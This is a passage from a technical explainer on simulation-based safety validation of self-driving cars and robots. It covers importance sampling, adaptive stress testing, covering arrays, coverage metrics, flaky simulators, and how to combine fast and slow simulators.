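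Drawing some of the runs, such as 10%, from the true distribution is one safeguard, because no weight can then exceed 10 and no single run can dominate the estimate. It would not have revealed the drone's second weakness, however, because 54 ordinary runs would almost certainly include no extreme gust. A tester who knows about both weaknesses can draw half of the gusts around 4.75 and half around −4.75, and about 540 runs are again enough. *Efficient rare event estimation for multimodal and high-dimensional system reliability* (2025) adapts such a mixture automatically and accurately estimated failure probabilities as low as 1 in 100,000 in numerical examples. The main difficulty is finding all the important ways a system can fail.

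### Searching for likely failures

*Certifiable Failure Rate Validation using Importance Sampling + Deep Learning* (2025), a set of lecture slides, distinguishes three goals of a search for failures: finding any failure, finding the most likely failure and estimating the failure rate. A method that is good at one may be unsuitable for another.

Adaptive stress testing looks for the most likely failure. Lee (2018), in *Adaptive Stress Testing*, used it to find near mid-air collisions involving a prototype system that warns aircraft of each other. At each time step, a second program, the solver, chooses a disturbance, such as sensor noise or a movement of another aircraft. The simulator computes what happens, and the system under test reacts. The solver uses reinforcement learning, trying many sequences of disturbances and repeating what earned a high reward. The reward is the logarithm of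 each disturbance's probability, with a large penalty if the run ends without a failure.

The logarithms matter because adding them is equivalent to multiplying the probabilities of the individual steps. If position noise has a standard deviation of 1 metre, a single error of 5 metres carries a penalty of 5²/2 = 12.5 points. Five errors of 1 metre carry a penalty of 0.5 points each, or 2.5 in total, so they are about 22,000 times (e¹⁰) as likely as the single large error. If both sequences lead to a collision, the solver learns to choose the second.

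Most early demonstrations used simple driving programs, but *Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles* (Warner, Eddy and colleagues, 2026) tested the planning software of a commercial self-driving truck. Another vehicle cut in ahead of the truck while noise distorted its apparent position. The study compared random noise, adaptive stress testing and a method based on a diffusion model. The diffusion method generates noise sequences, keeps the 30% that bring the vehicles closest together, retrains the model on them and repeats.

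| Method | Runs | Runs with a collision | Average log-probability of the noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random noise | 2,000 | None | – |
| Adaptive stress testing | 300 | About 95% | −2,870 |
| Diffusion model | 300 | About 3% | −1,491 |

By the rule of three, the 2,000 random runs show only that the truck collides in fewer than 0.15% of cases under this noise. The two search methods found collisions quickly, but their percentages are not failure rates, because both methods chose the noise to cause collisions. Stress testing caused far more collisions than the diffusion model, but they resembled one another and required noise that was much less likely. The diffusion model's nine collisions were more varied. In four, the truck could no longer have braked in time, and Warner and colleagues attribute the other five to the planner.

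The probabilities depend on a noise model that Warner and colleagues assumed rather than measured. They treat it as an upper limit, so a sensor that meets the specification should be at least as safe. But their model draws the noise independently at each time step, while the collisions that stress testing found required repeated errors to the left. Independent noise is extremely unlikely to produce such a sequence, but a misaligned sensor could produce it on every drive. Limiting the size of errors is therefore not enough if the errors can persist.

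A search can also provide the sampling distribution for an estimate. DNV, which inspects and certifies ships and industrial equipment, describes such a procedure in *why rare failures matter for the assurance of embodied ai*. The tester finds the likely failure region, concentrates the runs there, and then certifies the failure probability. The underlying paper, *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets* (2026), proposes an estimator whose error bound holds at a chosen level of confidence after a limited number of runs.

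### Simulated traffic that provokes crashes

The best-known application of importance sampling to self-driving cars is in *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles*, by Feng, Sun and colleagues (2023). In its simulations, the surrounding cars usually drive as people do in recorded traffic, but at selected moments a trained neural network makes one of them more likely to do something dangerous, such as cutting in. The simulator records how much more likely, so that it can weight any crash correctly.

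Training this network was difficult because very few events in traffic could lead to a crash. Feng and colleagues deleted the time steps without immediate danger and joined the rest together, which is what "dense" refers to. In their basic highway experiment, this removed 99.8% of the steps.

In that experiment, about one test in 310 ended in a crash, compared with one in 6.3 million with ordinary simulated traffic. Taking the first figure as the real crash rate would overestimate that rate by a factor of 20,000, but the two methods' estimates agreed after weighting. The table shows how many tests each method needed for a 90% confidence interval of plus or minus 30%.

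| Setting | Ordinary traffic | Trained traffic | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated two-lane highway, 400 metres per test | 190 million | 91,000 | 2,100 |
| Simulated three-lane highway, 25 kilometres per test | 1.7 million | 1,800 | 940 |
| Real car on a highway test track | 25 million | 156 | 160,000 |
| Real car on an urban test track | 21 million | 117 | 180,000 |

On the test tracks, a real car reacted to virtual traffic. The figures for ordinary traffic there are calculations, because 21 million tests would be too many to drive. Feng and colleagues also tried training the network on traffic that the network itself was changing. This version caused more and more crashes during training, but its estimate of the crash rate was too low.

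The weights can be correct only if the ordinary traffic is realistic, including how often people cause crashes. Recorded driving contains too few crashes to estimate this rate. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) therefore model human error directly in *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I*. At each time step, every simulated driver has a small chance of overlooking one of the six nearest road users for a while. This rule produces red-light violations, dangerous lane changes and conflicts in roundabouts. Liu and colleagues adjusted the error rates until the mix of crash types matched accident statistics.

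*Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II*, also by Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), reports that simulated human drivers crashed 2.93 times per million miles, compared with 3.00 in Michigan's accident records. The agreement partly results from the adjustment, so it is weaker evidence than a correct prediction would be. Autoware, an open-source driving system, crashed about once every 330 miles, or 1,000 times as often as human drivers. The estimate took about 3,500 laps of a simulated test site and 936 hours of computing.

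The tests also revealed faults that nobody had thought to look for. In a small roundabout, Autoware sometimes stopped and stayed there when another car edged in at a particular position. Its developers fixed the error after Liu and colleagues reported it. However, the simulator gave Autoware the exact position of every object, so the crash rate includes crashes caused by poor decisions in dangerous traffic, but not those caused by a camera or lidar missing something.

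### Correcting a model trained on too many rare cases

It often makes sense to train a model on many more rare events than it will encounter in use, because it cannot learn much from a handful of examples. But if half of its training cases contain an obstacle, the model learns that obstacles are present half the time and will overestimate their probability in use.

Developers can correct this with odds, which are the probability that something is the case divided by the probability that it is not. According to Bayes' rule, the odds of an obstacle are its odds before the sensor reading multiplied by how much more often such a reading occurs with an obstacle than without one. The second factor stays the same when only the share of obstacles changes. This gives

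corrected odds = model's odds × (real odds of an obstacle / odds of an obstacle in the training data)

Suppose the model outputs a probability of 0.9 that an obstacle is present, which means odds of 9. The odds in the training data were 1, but in use an obstacle is present in 1 of 10,000 cases, so the odds are 1/9,999. Multiplying the model's odds by 1/9,999 gives corrected odds of 9/9,999, or a probability of about 0.0009.

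Counting cases confirms this surprisingly low figure. Odds of 9 mean that the reading is nine times as common with an obstacle as without one. If it occurs in 9% of cases with an obstacle and 1% of cases without, a million cases include 9 such readings from the 100 cases with an obstacle and 9,999 from the 999,900 without. Only 9 of the 10,008 readings come from cases with an obstacle.

A low probability of an obstacle can still justify braking. If missing an obstacle is 1,000 times as bad as braking unnecessarily, the car should brake when the corrected odds of an obstacle exceed 1/1,000, which corresponds to an uncorrected output of about 0.91. The developer can choose this threshold properly only after correcting the output for how often obstacles really occur.

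The correction assumes that the model's confidence is well calibrated on its training mix and that obstacles look the same in training and in use. A simulation that is too idealised can violate both assumptions. If simulated obstacles are easier to recognise than real ones, changing the odds does not help.

Alternatively, developers can weight the training examples in the same way as test runs. If half the training cases are rare events but only 1 in 10,000 cases in use is, each rare example gets a weight of 0.0002 and each ordinary one a weight of almost 2. The model then learns the real frequency directly, but the rare examples have so little influence that much of the benefit of adding them may disappear.

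A policy that steers a car often doesn't output a probability that developers could correct. If pedestrians constantly step into the road in training, the policy may learn to drive too slowly past every pavement. Developers can adjust the reward or reduce the share of dangerous runs, but they also have to measure unnecessary braking in ordinary traffic, which they can't do with a test set of only emergencies.

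### Where rare events come from

Experts can list dangerous situations they know about. *Adaptive Failure Search Using Critical States from Domain Experts* (2023) uses states that experts consider critical to guide adaptive stress testing, which searches for failures. This can direct the search to plausible dangers, but experts are unlikely to think of a fault like the one in the roundabout.

Accident records provide real examples of rare events, but they overrepresent human mistakes, and an automated car may fail in different ways. They also leave out near misses and often lack details such as what each driver could see.

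Generative simulators can produce situations for which there are no recordings. Waymo (2026), which operates robotaxis in several American cities, presented the Waymo World Model in February of that year. It builds on Genie 3, a Google DeepMind model that was trained on a very large collection of videos and generates interactive scenes. Engineers can describe a scene in words, change the road layout or convert an ordinary dashcam video, and the model generates matching camera and lidar data. Waymo's examples include a tornado, a flooded street with floating furniture, a lorry facing the wrong way and an elephant.

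The announcement shows what these scenes look like but contains no measurements of their physical accuracy. Accuracy would be hard to measure for events that Waymo's cars have never encountered, because there are no recordings from the same sensors to compare with. The lidar data is a particular concern because Genie 3 learned from video and acquired lidar only in later training. A flooded street can look convincing even if the simulated laser pulses reflect off the water incorrectly.

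A scene that an engineer requests in words has no known probability. A tornado scene, for example, can show whether a car copes with a tornado, but it cannot contribute to an estimate of the crash rate without separate data on how often cars encounter tornadoes.

Rare events can disappear when a generative model produces scenes at random. Suppose one in 10,000 real recordings shows an overturned lorry, and a generator reproduces every frequency perfectly. A set of 10,000 generated scenes still has a 37% chance of containing none. A second generator trained only on that set would then have no examples of an overturned lorry to learn from. If each generator is trained on 10,000 scenes made by the previous one, there is a 73% chance that the fifth set contains no overturned lorry. A generator that produces too many typical scenes would lose it sooner. Developers can prevent this by including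 the original recordings in every round of training and by deliberately adding rare scenes at a known rate.

### Rare events that are too tidy

An invented rare event can be as unrealistically clean as an ordinary scenario. *Efficient Safety Testing of Autonomous Vehicles via Adaptive Search over Crash-Derived Scenarios* (2025) started with 143 real two-car crashes and focused on rear-end collisions. It built a basic scenario from the most common value of each condition, which gave clear weather, daylight, and a straight, dry road with no traffic lights and nothing blocking the view.

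Each choice is reasonable on its own, but together they remove most of the variation. If each of these six conditions applied to 80% of crashes independently of the others, only 26% of crashes would meet all six. A car's sensors are also most likely to have trouble in the remaining crashes, which involve rain, darkness or a blocked view.

Difficult traffic and poor sensing also tend to be tested separately. Liu and colleagues simulated a wide range of human errors but gave Autoware perfect information about its surroundings. Warner and colleagues distorted the truck's information but studied only one type of manoeuvre. A car that can handle a sudden lane change or a late lidar frame on its own may still crash when both happen at once. If each occurs independently in one run out of 1,000, plain simulation would combine them only about once in a million runs, so the tester has to combine them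 deliberately and weight the result to account for how rare the combination is.

Rare scenes also need the same noise, delays and gaps as ordinary ones. If a developer adds clean simulated accidents to noisy recordings of normal driving, a model can recognise an accident by the absence of noise, just as the detectors in the DARPA evaluation recognised attacks by an irrelevant counter. Simulating some ordinary driving in the same way as the accidents makes this shortcut less useful, because some of the clean data then shows ordinary driving.

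## How much of the input space can a simulation budget cover?

Developers who combine difficult conditions on purpose soon run out of computing time. A set of simulations takes

total time = number of scenarios × time per scenario ÷ number of machines

If ten parameters, such as the car's speed, the rain and the pedestrian's clothing, can each have five values, there are 5¹⁰, or 9,765,625, possible scenarios. At 30 seconds each, one machine would need about nine years to simulate them all. A hundred machines would need 34 days, but an eleventh parameter with five values would extend that to more than five months. The developer therefore has to choose a small fraction of the scenarios, and how they are chosen determines what the results can show.

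### Random sampling and Latin hypercube sampling

The simplest method is to draw every parameter value at random. By the rule of three, 300 runs have a 95% chance of hitting a dangerous region that contains 1% of the scenarios, however many parameters there are. Finding much rarer failures takes far more runs or importance sampling.

Random draws also miss some combinations of values. Ten parameters form 45 pairs, and each pair has 25 combinations of values, such as heavy rain with a dark coat. That makes 1,125 combinations, and 40 random runs miss about 20% of them on average.

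Latin hypercube sampling spreads the runs more evenly. For 40 runs, the developer divides each parameter's range into 40 equal slices, draws one value from each slice and shuffles the 40 values separately for each parameter. The first run uses the first value from each shuffled list, the second run the second value, and so on, so every slice of every parameter occurs exactly once. This makes averages more accurate if each parameter affects the result more or less separately. But it does not ensure that combinations of slices are covered, and 40 such runs still miss about 14% of the pairs on average.

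### Covering arrays

A pairwise covering array is a list of runs that contains every combination of values for any two parameters at least once. Other covering arrays do the same for any three or more parameters. A pairwise array can be short because each run in the ten-parameter example contains 45 pairs of values.

The smallest known pairwise array for this example has 36 runs. *On the Structure of Small Strength-2 Covering Arrays* (Kokkala, Meagher and colleagues, 2019) gives a lower limit of 30, so a slightly smaller array may exist. The sizes below for three and four parameters are the smallest known sizes listed in *Covering and radius-covering arrays* (Colbourn, Kéri and colleagues, 2010).

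| What the runs include | Runs | Time on one machine |
|---|---|---|
| Every pair of values | 36 | 18 minutes |
| Every combination of three values | 185 | 1.5 hours |
| Every combination of four values | 1,245 | 10.4 hours |
| Every complete scenario | 9,765,625 | 9.3 years |

*Partial Covering Arrays* (2016) explains that the number of runs grows only with the logarithm of the number of parameters, so an eleventh parameter adds few runs. Covering larger combinations of parameters takes many runs, so some researchers accept arrays that leave out a small share of those combinations.

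Finding a suitable array takes some work. Charles Colbourn, a mathematician at Arizona State University, maintained the standard online tables of the smallest known array sizes until 2025. Grömping (2026), in *Implementing uniform covering arrays based on the Colbourn tables*, reports that the tables are no longer on the university's website, although copies survive. The tables listed the sizes but included only hints about how to build the arrays, so Grömping has written software that constructs many of them.

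Some combinations are also impossible, such as snow at 30 °C. Deleting a run that contains one would also delete the 44 other pairs in that run, so the developer needs a method that avoids impossible combinations when generating the runs.

### A failure that pairwise coverage misses

Suppose a car fails to detect a pedestrian only if it is night, the road is wet and the pedestrian's coat is dark. The five runs below are a pairwise array for four conditions with two values each. NIST, the US standards institute, notes that such an array needs at least five runs.

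| Run | Light | Road | Coat | Lidar frame |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Night | Wet | Pale | On time |
| 2 | Night | Dry | Dark | Late |
| 3 | Day | Wet | Dark | Late |
| 4 | Day | Dry | Pale | Late |
| 5 | Day | Dry | Dark | On time |

Run 1 combines night with a wet road, run 2 combines night with a dark coat, and run 3 combines a wet road with a dark coat. No run combines all three conditions, so the car passes every run. An array that includes every combination of three values would reveal the failure, but it needs eight runs, half of the 16 possible scenarios.

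The gap is larger with ten parameters. Each run contains 120 combinations of three values, so 36 runs contain at most 4,320 of the 15,000 that exist, or 29%. Developers rarely know in advance how many conditions must combine to cause a failure, and an array that covers every combination of four values can still miss a failure that requires five.

A covering array also uses a single value to represent each range. An array with speeds of 30, 40, 50, 60 and 70 km/h can miss a failure that occurs only between 43 and 47 km/h. Drawing a random speed from each range may find such a failure, but is not guaranteed to.

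### Searching the dangerous regions

A search uses the results of earlier runs to choose the next ones. The developer scores each run by how close it came to a failure, for example by the smallest gap between the car and the pedestrian. The program then makes small changes to the most dangerous scenarios, simulates the new versions and repeats. Adaptive stress testing works similarly.

A search can find failures quickly, but it gives no guarantee about regions it never visited. Its results also depend on how it scores danger. If the score uses only distance, a car that creeps past a parked van with 30 centimetres to spare ranks as more dangerous than one that misses a child by a metre at 60 km/h. *Testing Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) argues that such substitute measures are not accurate enough to reproduce failure situations, and criticises search methods for neglecting ordinary driving.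 A developer can reduce both problems by running a covering array first and then starting separate searches from several of its most dangerous runs.

### Ways to measure coverage

Coverage is the share of the possible situations, or of their combinations, that the simulated data represents. The most direct measure divides each parameter into ranges, called bins, and counts how many contain at least one run. *WM-Cov* (2026), a method for testing driving systems in simulators that a neural network generates, combines the coverage of single bins with the coverage of pairs:

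coverage = α × (weighted average for single bins) + (1 − α) × (coverage of pairs)

The developer chooses α between 0 and 1. With α = 0.5, a test set that fills 90% of the single bins and 40% of the pairs scores 65%. A set that fills 65% of each gets the same score, so a developer should check the two percentages separately.

Other measures use broader classes. *Assessing behaviour coverage in a multi-agent system simulation for autonomous vehicle testing* (2025) distinguishes coverage of scenarios, which unfold over time, from coverage of situations, such as the positions of all vehicles before the simulation begins. It also describes coverage of the system's requirements. Sahu and Carlan (2024), in *Towards Defect-based Testing for Safety-critical ML Components*, measure how many combinations of labels, such as weather and lighting, occur in a set of images. Their software can suggest missing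 combinations, but some are unlikely, such as sunshine with snow and a rainbow, so someone has to check which are worth simulating.

A coverage figure means little unless readers know what was counted. In the ten-parameter example, the 36-run array covers 100% of single values and of pairs of values, but at most 29% of three-value combinations and 0.0004% of complete scenarios.

Researchers have also tried to measure coverage inside the trained network. The basic measure, neuron coverage, is the share of the network's neurons that at least one test input activates above a chosen level. The idea comes from software testing, where developers check that their tests run every line of a program, because a test cannot expose an error in a line it never runs. The analogy is weak because an error in a neural network usually results from many neurons together rather than from one.

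### Does higher coverage reveal more faults?

Most of the evidence on neuron coverage and its variants is negative. *Revisiting Deep Neural Network Test Coverage from the Test Effectiveness Perspective* (2020) built 200 test sets of 1,000 images each for an image classifier. The sets contained different shares of adversarial images, which an attacker has altered slightly to make the classifier fail. A useful coverage measure should have been higher for sets with more of these images. One of the more elaborate measures tended to be lower for those sets, with a correlation of −0.54. Five other measures showed no clear positive relationship either.

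*Black-Box Testing of Deep Neural Networks Through Test Case Diversity* (2021) examined seven coverage measures on six model-dataset pairs with five test set sizes, giving 210 cases. It concluded that coverage was not a good indicator of how many faults a test set finds. *An Overview of Structural Coverage Metrics for Testing Neural Networks* (2022) found that many such measures don't respond to the variety of the test inputs or to their ability to reveal defects.

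Retraining that increased networks' neuron coverage did not necessarily make them more robust either, according to experiments reviewed in *Is Neuron Coverage Needed to Make Person Detection More Robust?* (2022). *Statistical Challenges with Dataset Construction* (2024) offers an explanation. High neuron coverage shows that the test inputs activate the features the network learned in training. This matters especially for simulated data, because if training and test data come from the same over-idealised simulator, coverage can be high even though both lack the same disturbances.

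Some proposed coverage measures cannot serve as a target. *Revisiting "Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing"* (2026) found that NLC, a leading recent measure, has no upper limit, so a developer can use it to compare two test sets but not to tell what share of the testing is complete.

The evidence on covering combinations of input values is more favourable but limited. In *Systematic Training and Testing for Machine Learning Using Combinatorial Interaction Testing*, Cody, Lanus and colleagues (2022) used this kind of coverage to select images of handwritten digits. They report that it helped them find demanding test sets, training sets that made models more robust, and data for adapting a model to new conditions. Handwritten digits are far simpler than traffic, so the result may not carry over.

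Sahu and Carlan applied their process to recognizing stop signs and railway tracks. The models did worse on the extended test sets, which the researchers interpret as a sign that these sets contained more critical cases. But the process also adds noise and deliberate attacks, so the decline may not be due to better coverage. The researchers acknowledge that nobody has yet shown how measures of data quality help to detect or reduce defects.

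Safety guidance goes further than this evidence supports. The University of York's *Sufficiency of training data* calls on developers to demonstrate that their training data sufficiently covers all operating scenarios, but gives no measure or threshold for coverage. Low coverage of known conditions is a good reason to add data, because a model has little basis for handling conditions absent from its training data, but high coverage is much weaker grounds for concluding that the model is safe.

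### Repeats or new scenarios

The calculations so far assume that a scenario always has the same result. With random sensor noise, a car can pass a scenario once and fail it the next time. Even without deliberate noise, simulators do not always repeat a run exactly. *Delta Debugging for Cyber-Physical Systems with Flaky Test Executions* (2026) lists physics calculations, image rendering and parallel processing as possible causes. *On Determinism of Game Engines used for Simulation-based Autonomous Vehicle Verification* (2021) found that results in the CARLA simulator varied between runs with identical starting conditions, especially after collisions and when the computer was busy.

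A test is flaky if it sometimes passes and sometimes fails without any change to the system. *Machine Learning-based Test Selection for Simulation-based Testing of Self-driving Cars Software* (2022) observed this in 1% to 5% of its tests. Osikowicz, McMinn and Shin (2025) studied flakiness in CARLA in *Empirically evaluating flaky tests for autonomous driving systems in simulated environments*. According to *Detecting and Mitigating Flakiness in REST API Fuzzing* (2026), they found that a third of the driving scenarios were potentially flaky. This large difference suggests that developers should measure flakiness in their own simulator.

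Repeating a scenario uses time that could go to a new one. Suppose a car fails in 30% of the runs in which certain conditions occur together, and nothing else in the scenario affects whether it fails. With about an hour and a half of computing time, the developer can run the pairwise array five times or the array for combinations of three values once.

| Plan | Chance of finding a failure that needs two conditions | Chance of finding a failure that needs three |
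|---|---|---|
| Pairwise array five times (180 runs) | At least 83% | At most 24% on average |
| Three-value array once (185 runs) | At least 83% | At least 30% |

The larger array includes each pair at least five times, because the pair has to occur with all five values of any third parameter. The chance of seeing at least one failure in five runs is 1 − 0.7⁵, or 83%, the same as with five exact repeats. The new scenarios therefore repeat the pairs and also include the combinations that the pairwise array leaves out.

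Exact repeats are necessary when the developer wants to know about one particular scenario. If the car failed it before a software update and passes it once afterwards, the update may have changed nothing, because the old version also had a 70% chance of passing. The old version would have had only a 4% chance of passing nine times in a row.

Repeats can also save time if a scenario takes long to set up. To estimate an average, such as the mean stopping distance over all operating conditions, the best number of runs per scenario is approximately

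√((setup time ÷ run time) × (noise variance ÷ variance between scenarios))

Suppose that loading a scenario takes 120 seconds and running it once takes 30, and that the noise variance is four times the variance between scenarios. The formula gives √(4 × 4), or four runs per scenario. A single run per scenario would need 56% more computing time for the same precision. If loading takes no time, one run per scenario is always best for this purpose.

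The noise is rarely equally strong everywhere, so giving every scenario the same number of repeats is usually wasteful. *Replication or exploration?* (Binois, Huang and colleagues, 2017) describes a method for choosing which noisy simulations to run when building a statistical model that predicts the result of any scenario. The method calculates which next run would most reduce the model's average uncertainty. That run may be a repeat where the noise is strong, or a new scenario where the model has little information. Repeats also make the model faster to fit, because fitting uses only the average result for each distinct scenario. The fitting time grows with the cube of the number of distinct scenarios, so fitting to 1,000 runs spread over 100 scenarios takes roughly a thousandth of the time of fitting to 1,000 different scenarios.

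Noise is a particular problem for searches, because a search builds on the runs with the worst scores. Some of those scores are bad only by chance, so the search may spend simulation time on variations of a harmless scenario. Amini, Naseri and Nejati (2023), in *Evaluating the Impact of Flaky Simulators on Testing Autonomous Driving Systems*, studied two simulators in five test set-ups and found that inconsistent results were common and could significantly affect such searches. *Simulator Ensembles for Trustworthy Autonomous Driving Systems Testing* (2025) proposes running each scenario in two simulators and prioritizing those that give the same result in both. This takes at least twice as many runs, and both simulators can still give the same wrong result if they share an error. Repeating only the most dangerous runs before building on them requires less simulation, but does not reveal errors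 in the simulator.

### When to stop

A developer who runs a complete covering array can stop after its last test, because the coverage guarantee then holds. With random sampling, the developer can set a limit for the failure rate and calculate in advance how many runs are needed. Neither stopping rule shows whether further testing would reveal new kinds of failure.

For random runs, the failures themselves provide an estimate:

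chance that the next run reveals a new kind of failure ≈ kinds of failure seen exactly once ÷ number of runs

If six kinds of failure have each appeared exactly once in 2,000 runs, the chance that the next run reveals a new kind is about 0.3%. At 30 seconds per run, the developer can expect to wait almost three hours for one. The estimate doesn't work for a search, because a search keeps returning to similar scenarios. It also doesn't measure how serious the next failure would be.

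In practice, companies combine several criteria to decide when they have tested enough. Experts interviewed by Song and colleagues mentioned coverage, requirements set before testing, mileage targets and engineering experience. Two said they also look for saturation, the point at which more driving no longer produces unexpected behaviour. Two others said limited time and resources affect how much they test. None reported an established method for deciding when scenarios cover enough.

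Saturation can also be misleading, because a generator that can produce only a limited range of scenarios stops yielding new results once that range is exhausted. *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (2025) similarly argues that even unlimited recorded driving data may never reach full coverage if the collection method systematically leaves something out.

The most fundamental objection is that a coverage score includes only the dimensions somebody listed, so it cannot show that one is missing. Suppose the developer in the ten-parameter example realises that the delay of the lidar frames also matters and adds it as an eleventh parameter with five values. All 36 runs used the same delay, so they now include only 1,175 of the 1,375 possible pairs. Pairwise coverage falls from 100% to 85%, although neither the runs nor the car has changed.

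Information from outside the list of existing dimensions can solve this problem, but more runs along those dimensions cannot. Song and colleagues describe companies that turn failures, interventions and unfamiliar situations on the road into new test scenarios. Sahu and Carlan recommend a monitor that recognises unfamiliar inputs during use and restricts what the system does with them. The monitor also needs testing, because a new situation can produce sensor readings that look familiar.

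## When is simulation time better spent on realism than on more runs?

If total simulation time is fixed, a simulator that takes twice as long per run covers half as many scenarios. The extra detail is worth covering fewer scenarios if it often changes the result, such as whether a car stops in time or what a policy learns to do. Developers can measure how often that happens by running the same scenarios in a fast and a slow simulator.

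### What makes a realistic simulator slow

Rendering camera images is often the slowest part of a simulation. In ray tracing, the renderer follows paths of light backwards from the camera as they bounce from surface to surface. A 1,920 by 1,080 image has about 2 million pixels, so following 64 paths per pixel, with four bounces each, requires calculating about 530 million intersections between rays and surfaces. Using fewer paths makes the image grainier, and halving the grain takes four times as many paths.

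Detailed physics is slow mainly because it needs small time steps. A ten-second scenario takes 100 steps of a tenth of a second each, but 10,000 steps of a millisecond each. Contacts between hard objects need the short steps. If a metal peg moves too far in one step, it may be deep inside the wall of the hole before the simulator detects the contact and pushes it out with far too much force. When several bodies touch, the forces between them also depend on one another, so the simulator has to solve for all of them together at every step.

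A fast driving simulator avoids most of the work of rendering by treating each road user as a box with a known position and speed. *TerraZero* (Wu, Rangesh and colleagues, 2026) reports that simulators that render camera images, such as CARLA, manage only tens of frames per second. Its own box-based simulator reaches 1.3 million agent-steps per second on one graphics processor, where an agent-step moves one road user forward by one time step. A frame can contain many road users, so the two figures are not directly comparable, but the difference is still very large.

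Some kinds of realism add very little simulation time. TerraZero includes traffic lights, construction zones, jaywalking pedestrians and separate movement rules for cars, trucks and bicycles, yet it is faster than PufferDrive, an older simulator with only one type of vehicle and no traffic lights. In *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen (2026) noticed that cars in their version of PufferDrive took sharp bends at impossible speeds. They corrected this by limiting the tyres' grip, which needs no rendering or detailed contact physics.

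### A fast simulator that found no failures

*SimFusion* directly compares fast and slow simulators for testing two driving systems. Autoware Mini, a small version of Autoware, had to brake for a crossing pedestrian and react to a car cutting in. FrenetiX, which plans a vehicle's path, had to change lanes on a busy motorway. Each system ran in one slow simulator (CARLA or BeamNG.tech) and one fast one. The study used more than 27,000 simulations and about 480 hours of computing.

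The fast simulators were only 1.8 to 4 times as fast as the slow ones, probably in part because the driving software takes time in both. All the methods used the same kind of search for dangerous scenarios and had the same computing time in each scenario. They differed only in how they evaluated the candidates. The table shows averages over six searches. A failure counts only if it also occurs in the slow simulator.

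| Method | Emergency braking (3 hours) | Cut-in (2.5 hours) | Lane change (6 hours) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast simulator only | 663 tests, 17 failures | 612 tests, 0 failures | 273 tests, 6 failures |
| Slow simulator only | 360 tests, 76 failures | 320 tests, 129 failures | 70 tests, 16 failures |
| Surrogate model | 310 tests, 164 failures | 825 tests, 88 failures | 267 tests, 37 failures |
| Choice between fast and slow | 410 tests, 247 failures | 305 tests, 177 failures | 118 tests, 44 failures |

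In the cut-in scenario, the fast simulator ran almost twice as many tests as the slow one but found no confirmed failures in any of the six searches. More time would probably not have helped much, because a search in the wrong simulator keeps returning to scenarios that are dangerous only in that simulator.

### Predicting when the two simulators agree

The most successful method in the table chooses a simulator for each scenario. To prepare it, the researchers ran 592 scenarios in both the fast and the slow simulator and recorded whether the verdicts matched, which they did in 78.5% of scenarios for Autoware Mini and 62.3% for FrenetiX. They then trained a classifier to predict agreement from the scenario's parameters, such as the car's speed and the pedestrian's distance.

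For emergency braking, the classifier looks up the seven scenarios most similar to the new one among those already run in both simulators. In the basic form of this method, if the simulators agreed on six of the seven, the estimated chance of agreement on the new scenario is 86%. The new scenario goes to the fast simulator if this estimate exceeds 80% and to the slow one otherwise. The classifier only has to predict whether more detail would change the verdict, which *SimFusion* argues is easier than predicting what the car will do.

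Averaged over the three scenarios, this method found 2.1 times as many confirmed failures as the slow simulator alone, with 31% fewer slow runs during the search. The ratio of confirmed failures ranged from 1.4 in the cut-in scenario to 3.2 in emergency braking. The method also found more kinds of failure in every scenario, although most of the failures it found in emergency braking belonged to a few kinds.

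Much of the gain came from using both simulators. When the researchers replaced the classifier with a random choice, the full method found only 17% more failures than the random version for Autoware Mini and 22% more for FrenetiX. By these figures, choosing at random would still have found about 1.8 times as many failures as the slow simulator alone for Autoware Mini, and 2.2 times as many for FrenetiX. In the cut-in scenario, saved time cannot explain the gain, because the method ran slightly fewer tests than the slow simulator. The researchers suggest that switching simulators also leads the search to different parts of the scenario space.

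Collecting the paired runs for Autoware Mini beforehand took 7.4 hours, more than twice as long as one emergency-braking search. Spreading this time over six searches raises the average time per confirmed failure from 44 to 62 seconds. For a single search, the average would be about 152 seconds, slightly more than the 142 seconds for the slow simulator alone. The method therefore saves time only if developers reuse the classifier, and a major change to the driving software might require new paired runs. These times exclude the slow runs later used to confirm the failures.

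A pass in the fast simulator was weak evidence of safety, even when the classifier had chosen that simulator. When the researchers repeated a sample of these passes in the slow simulator, 20% failed for emergency braking and 16% for FrenetiX. About 170 of the 410 tests in an emergency-braking search ran only in the fast simulator, so each search may have missed around 30 failures. Missing them is acceptable if the aim is to find many failures to fix, but not if it is to report how often the car fails.

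### Surrogate models

A surrogate model is a statistical model that predicts the result of a simulation without running it. Developers train it on a limited number of slow runs, after which each prediction takes a fraction of a second. It can therefore evaluate far more scenarios than even a fast simulator, but its only information about the system under test comes from the runs used to train it.

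The surrogate in the table predicts each scenario's danger scores, such as the smallest distance to the pedestrian. Suppose a distance below 1 metre is a failure and the surrogate's typical error is 0.5 metres. If it predicts 3 metres, the whole range from 2.5 to 3.5 metres is a pass, so the search accepts the prediction. If it predicts 1.2 metres, the range from 0.7 to 1.7 metres includes both failures and passes, so the search runs the scenario in the slow simulator.

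Using a surrogate to predict the slow simulator's results worked well for emergency braking, which has only three parameters. The search found more than twice as many failures as it did with the slow simulator alone. In the cut-in scenario, the surrogate let the search evaluate 825 scenarios instead of 320, but the search found a third fewer failures. If a surrogate predicts with high confidence that a dangerous region is safe, the search avoids that region, and more predictions don't correct the error.

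More advanced surrogates, like the statistical model that Binois and colleagues use to choose between repeats and new scenarios, also estimate how uncertain each prediction is. *Enabling risk and reliability analysis in next-generation computational tools via multifidelity methods* (Chaudhuri and Willcox, 2026) describes how such a model can also be used to choose the simulator for each run, by comparing the expected reduction in uncertainty per unit of computing time. If the goal is to estimate a failure probability, the most useful runs are mostly near the boundary between passing and failing. The fast simulator can often rule out the clearly safe scenarios, which leaves a narrow band for the slow one.

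Thibeault and Pedrielli (2025), in *MultiCoSim*, suggest treating the simulator's level of detail as one more parameter in the search. The program could then look for the fastest version of the simulator that still reproduces a failure. They demonstrate software that makes this possible, including for a drone's autopilot, but do not measure how much time it saves.

### Combining two simulators in one estimate

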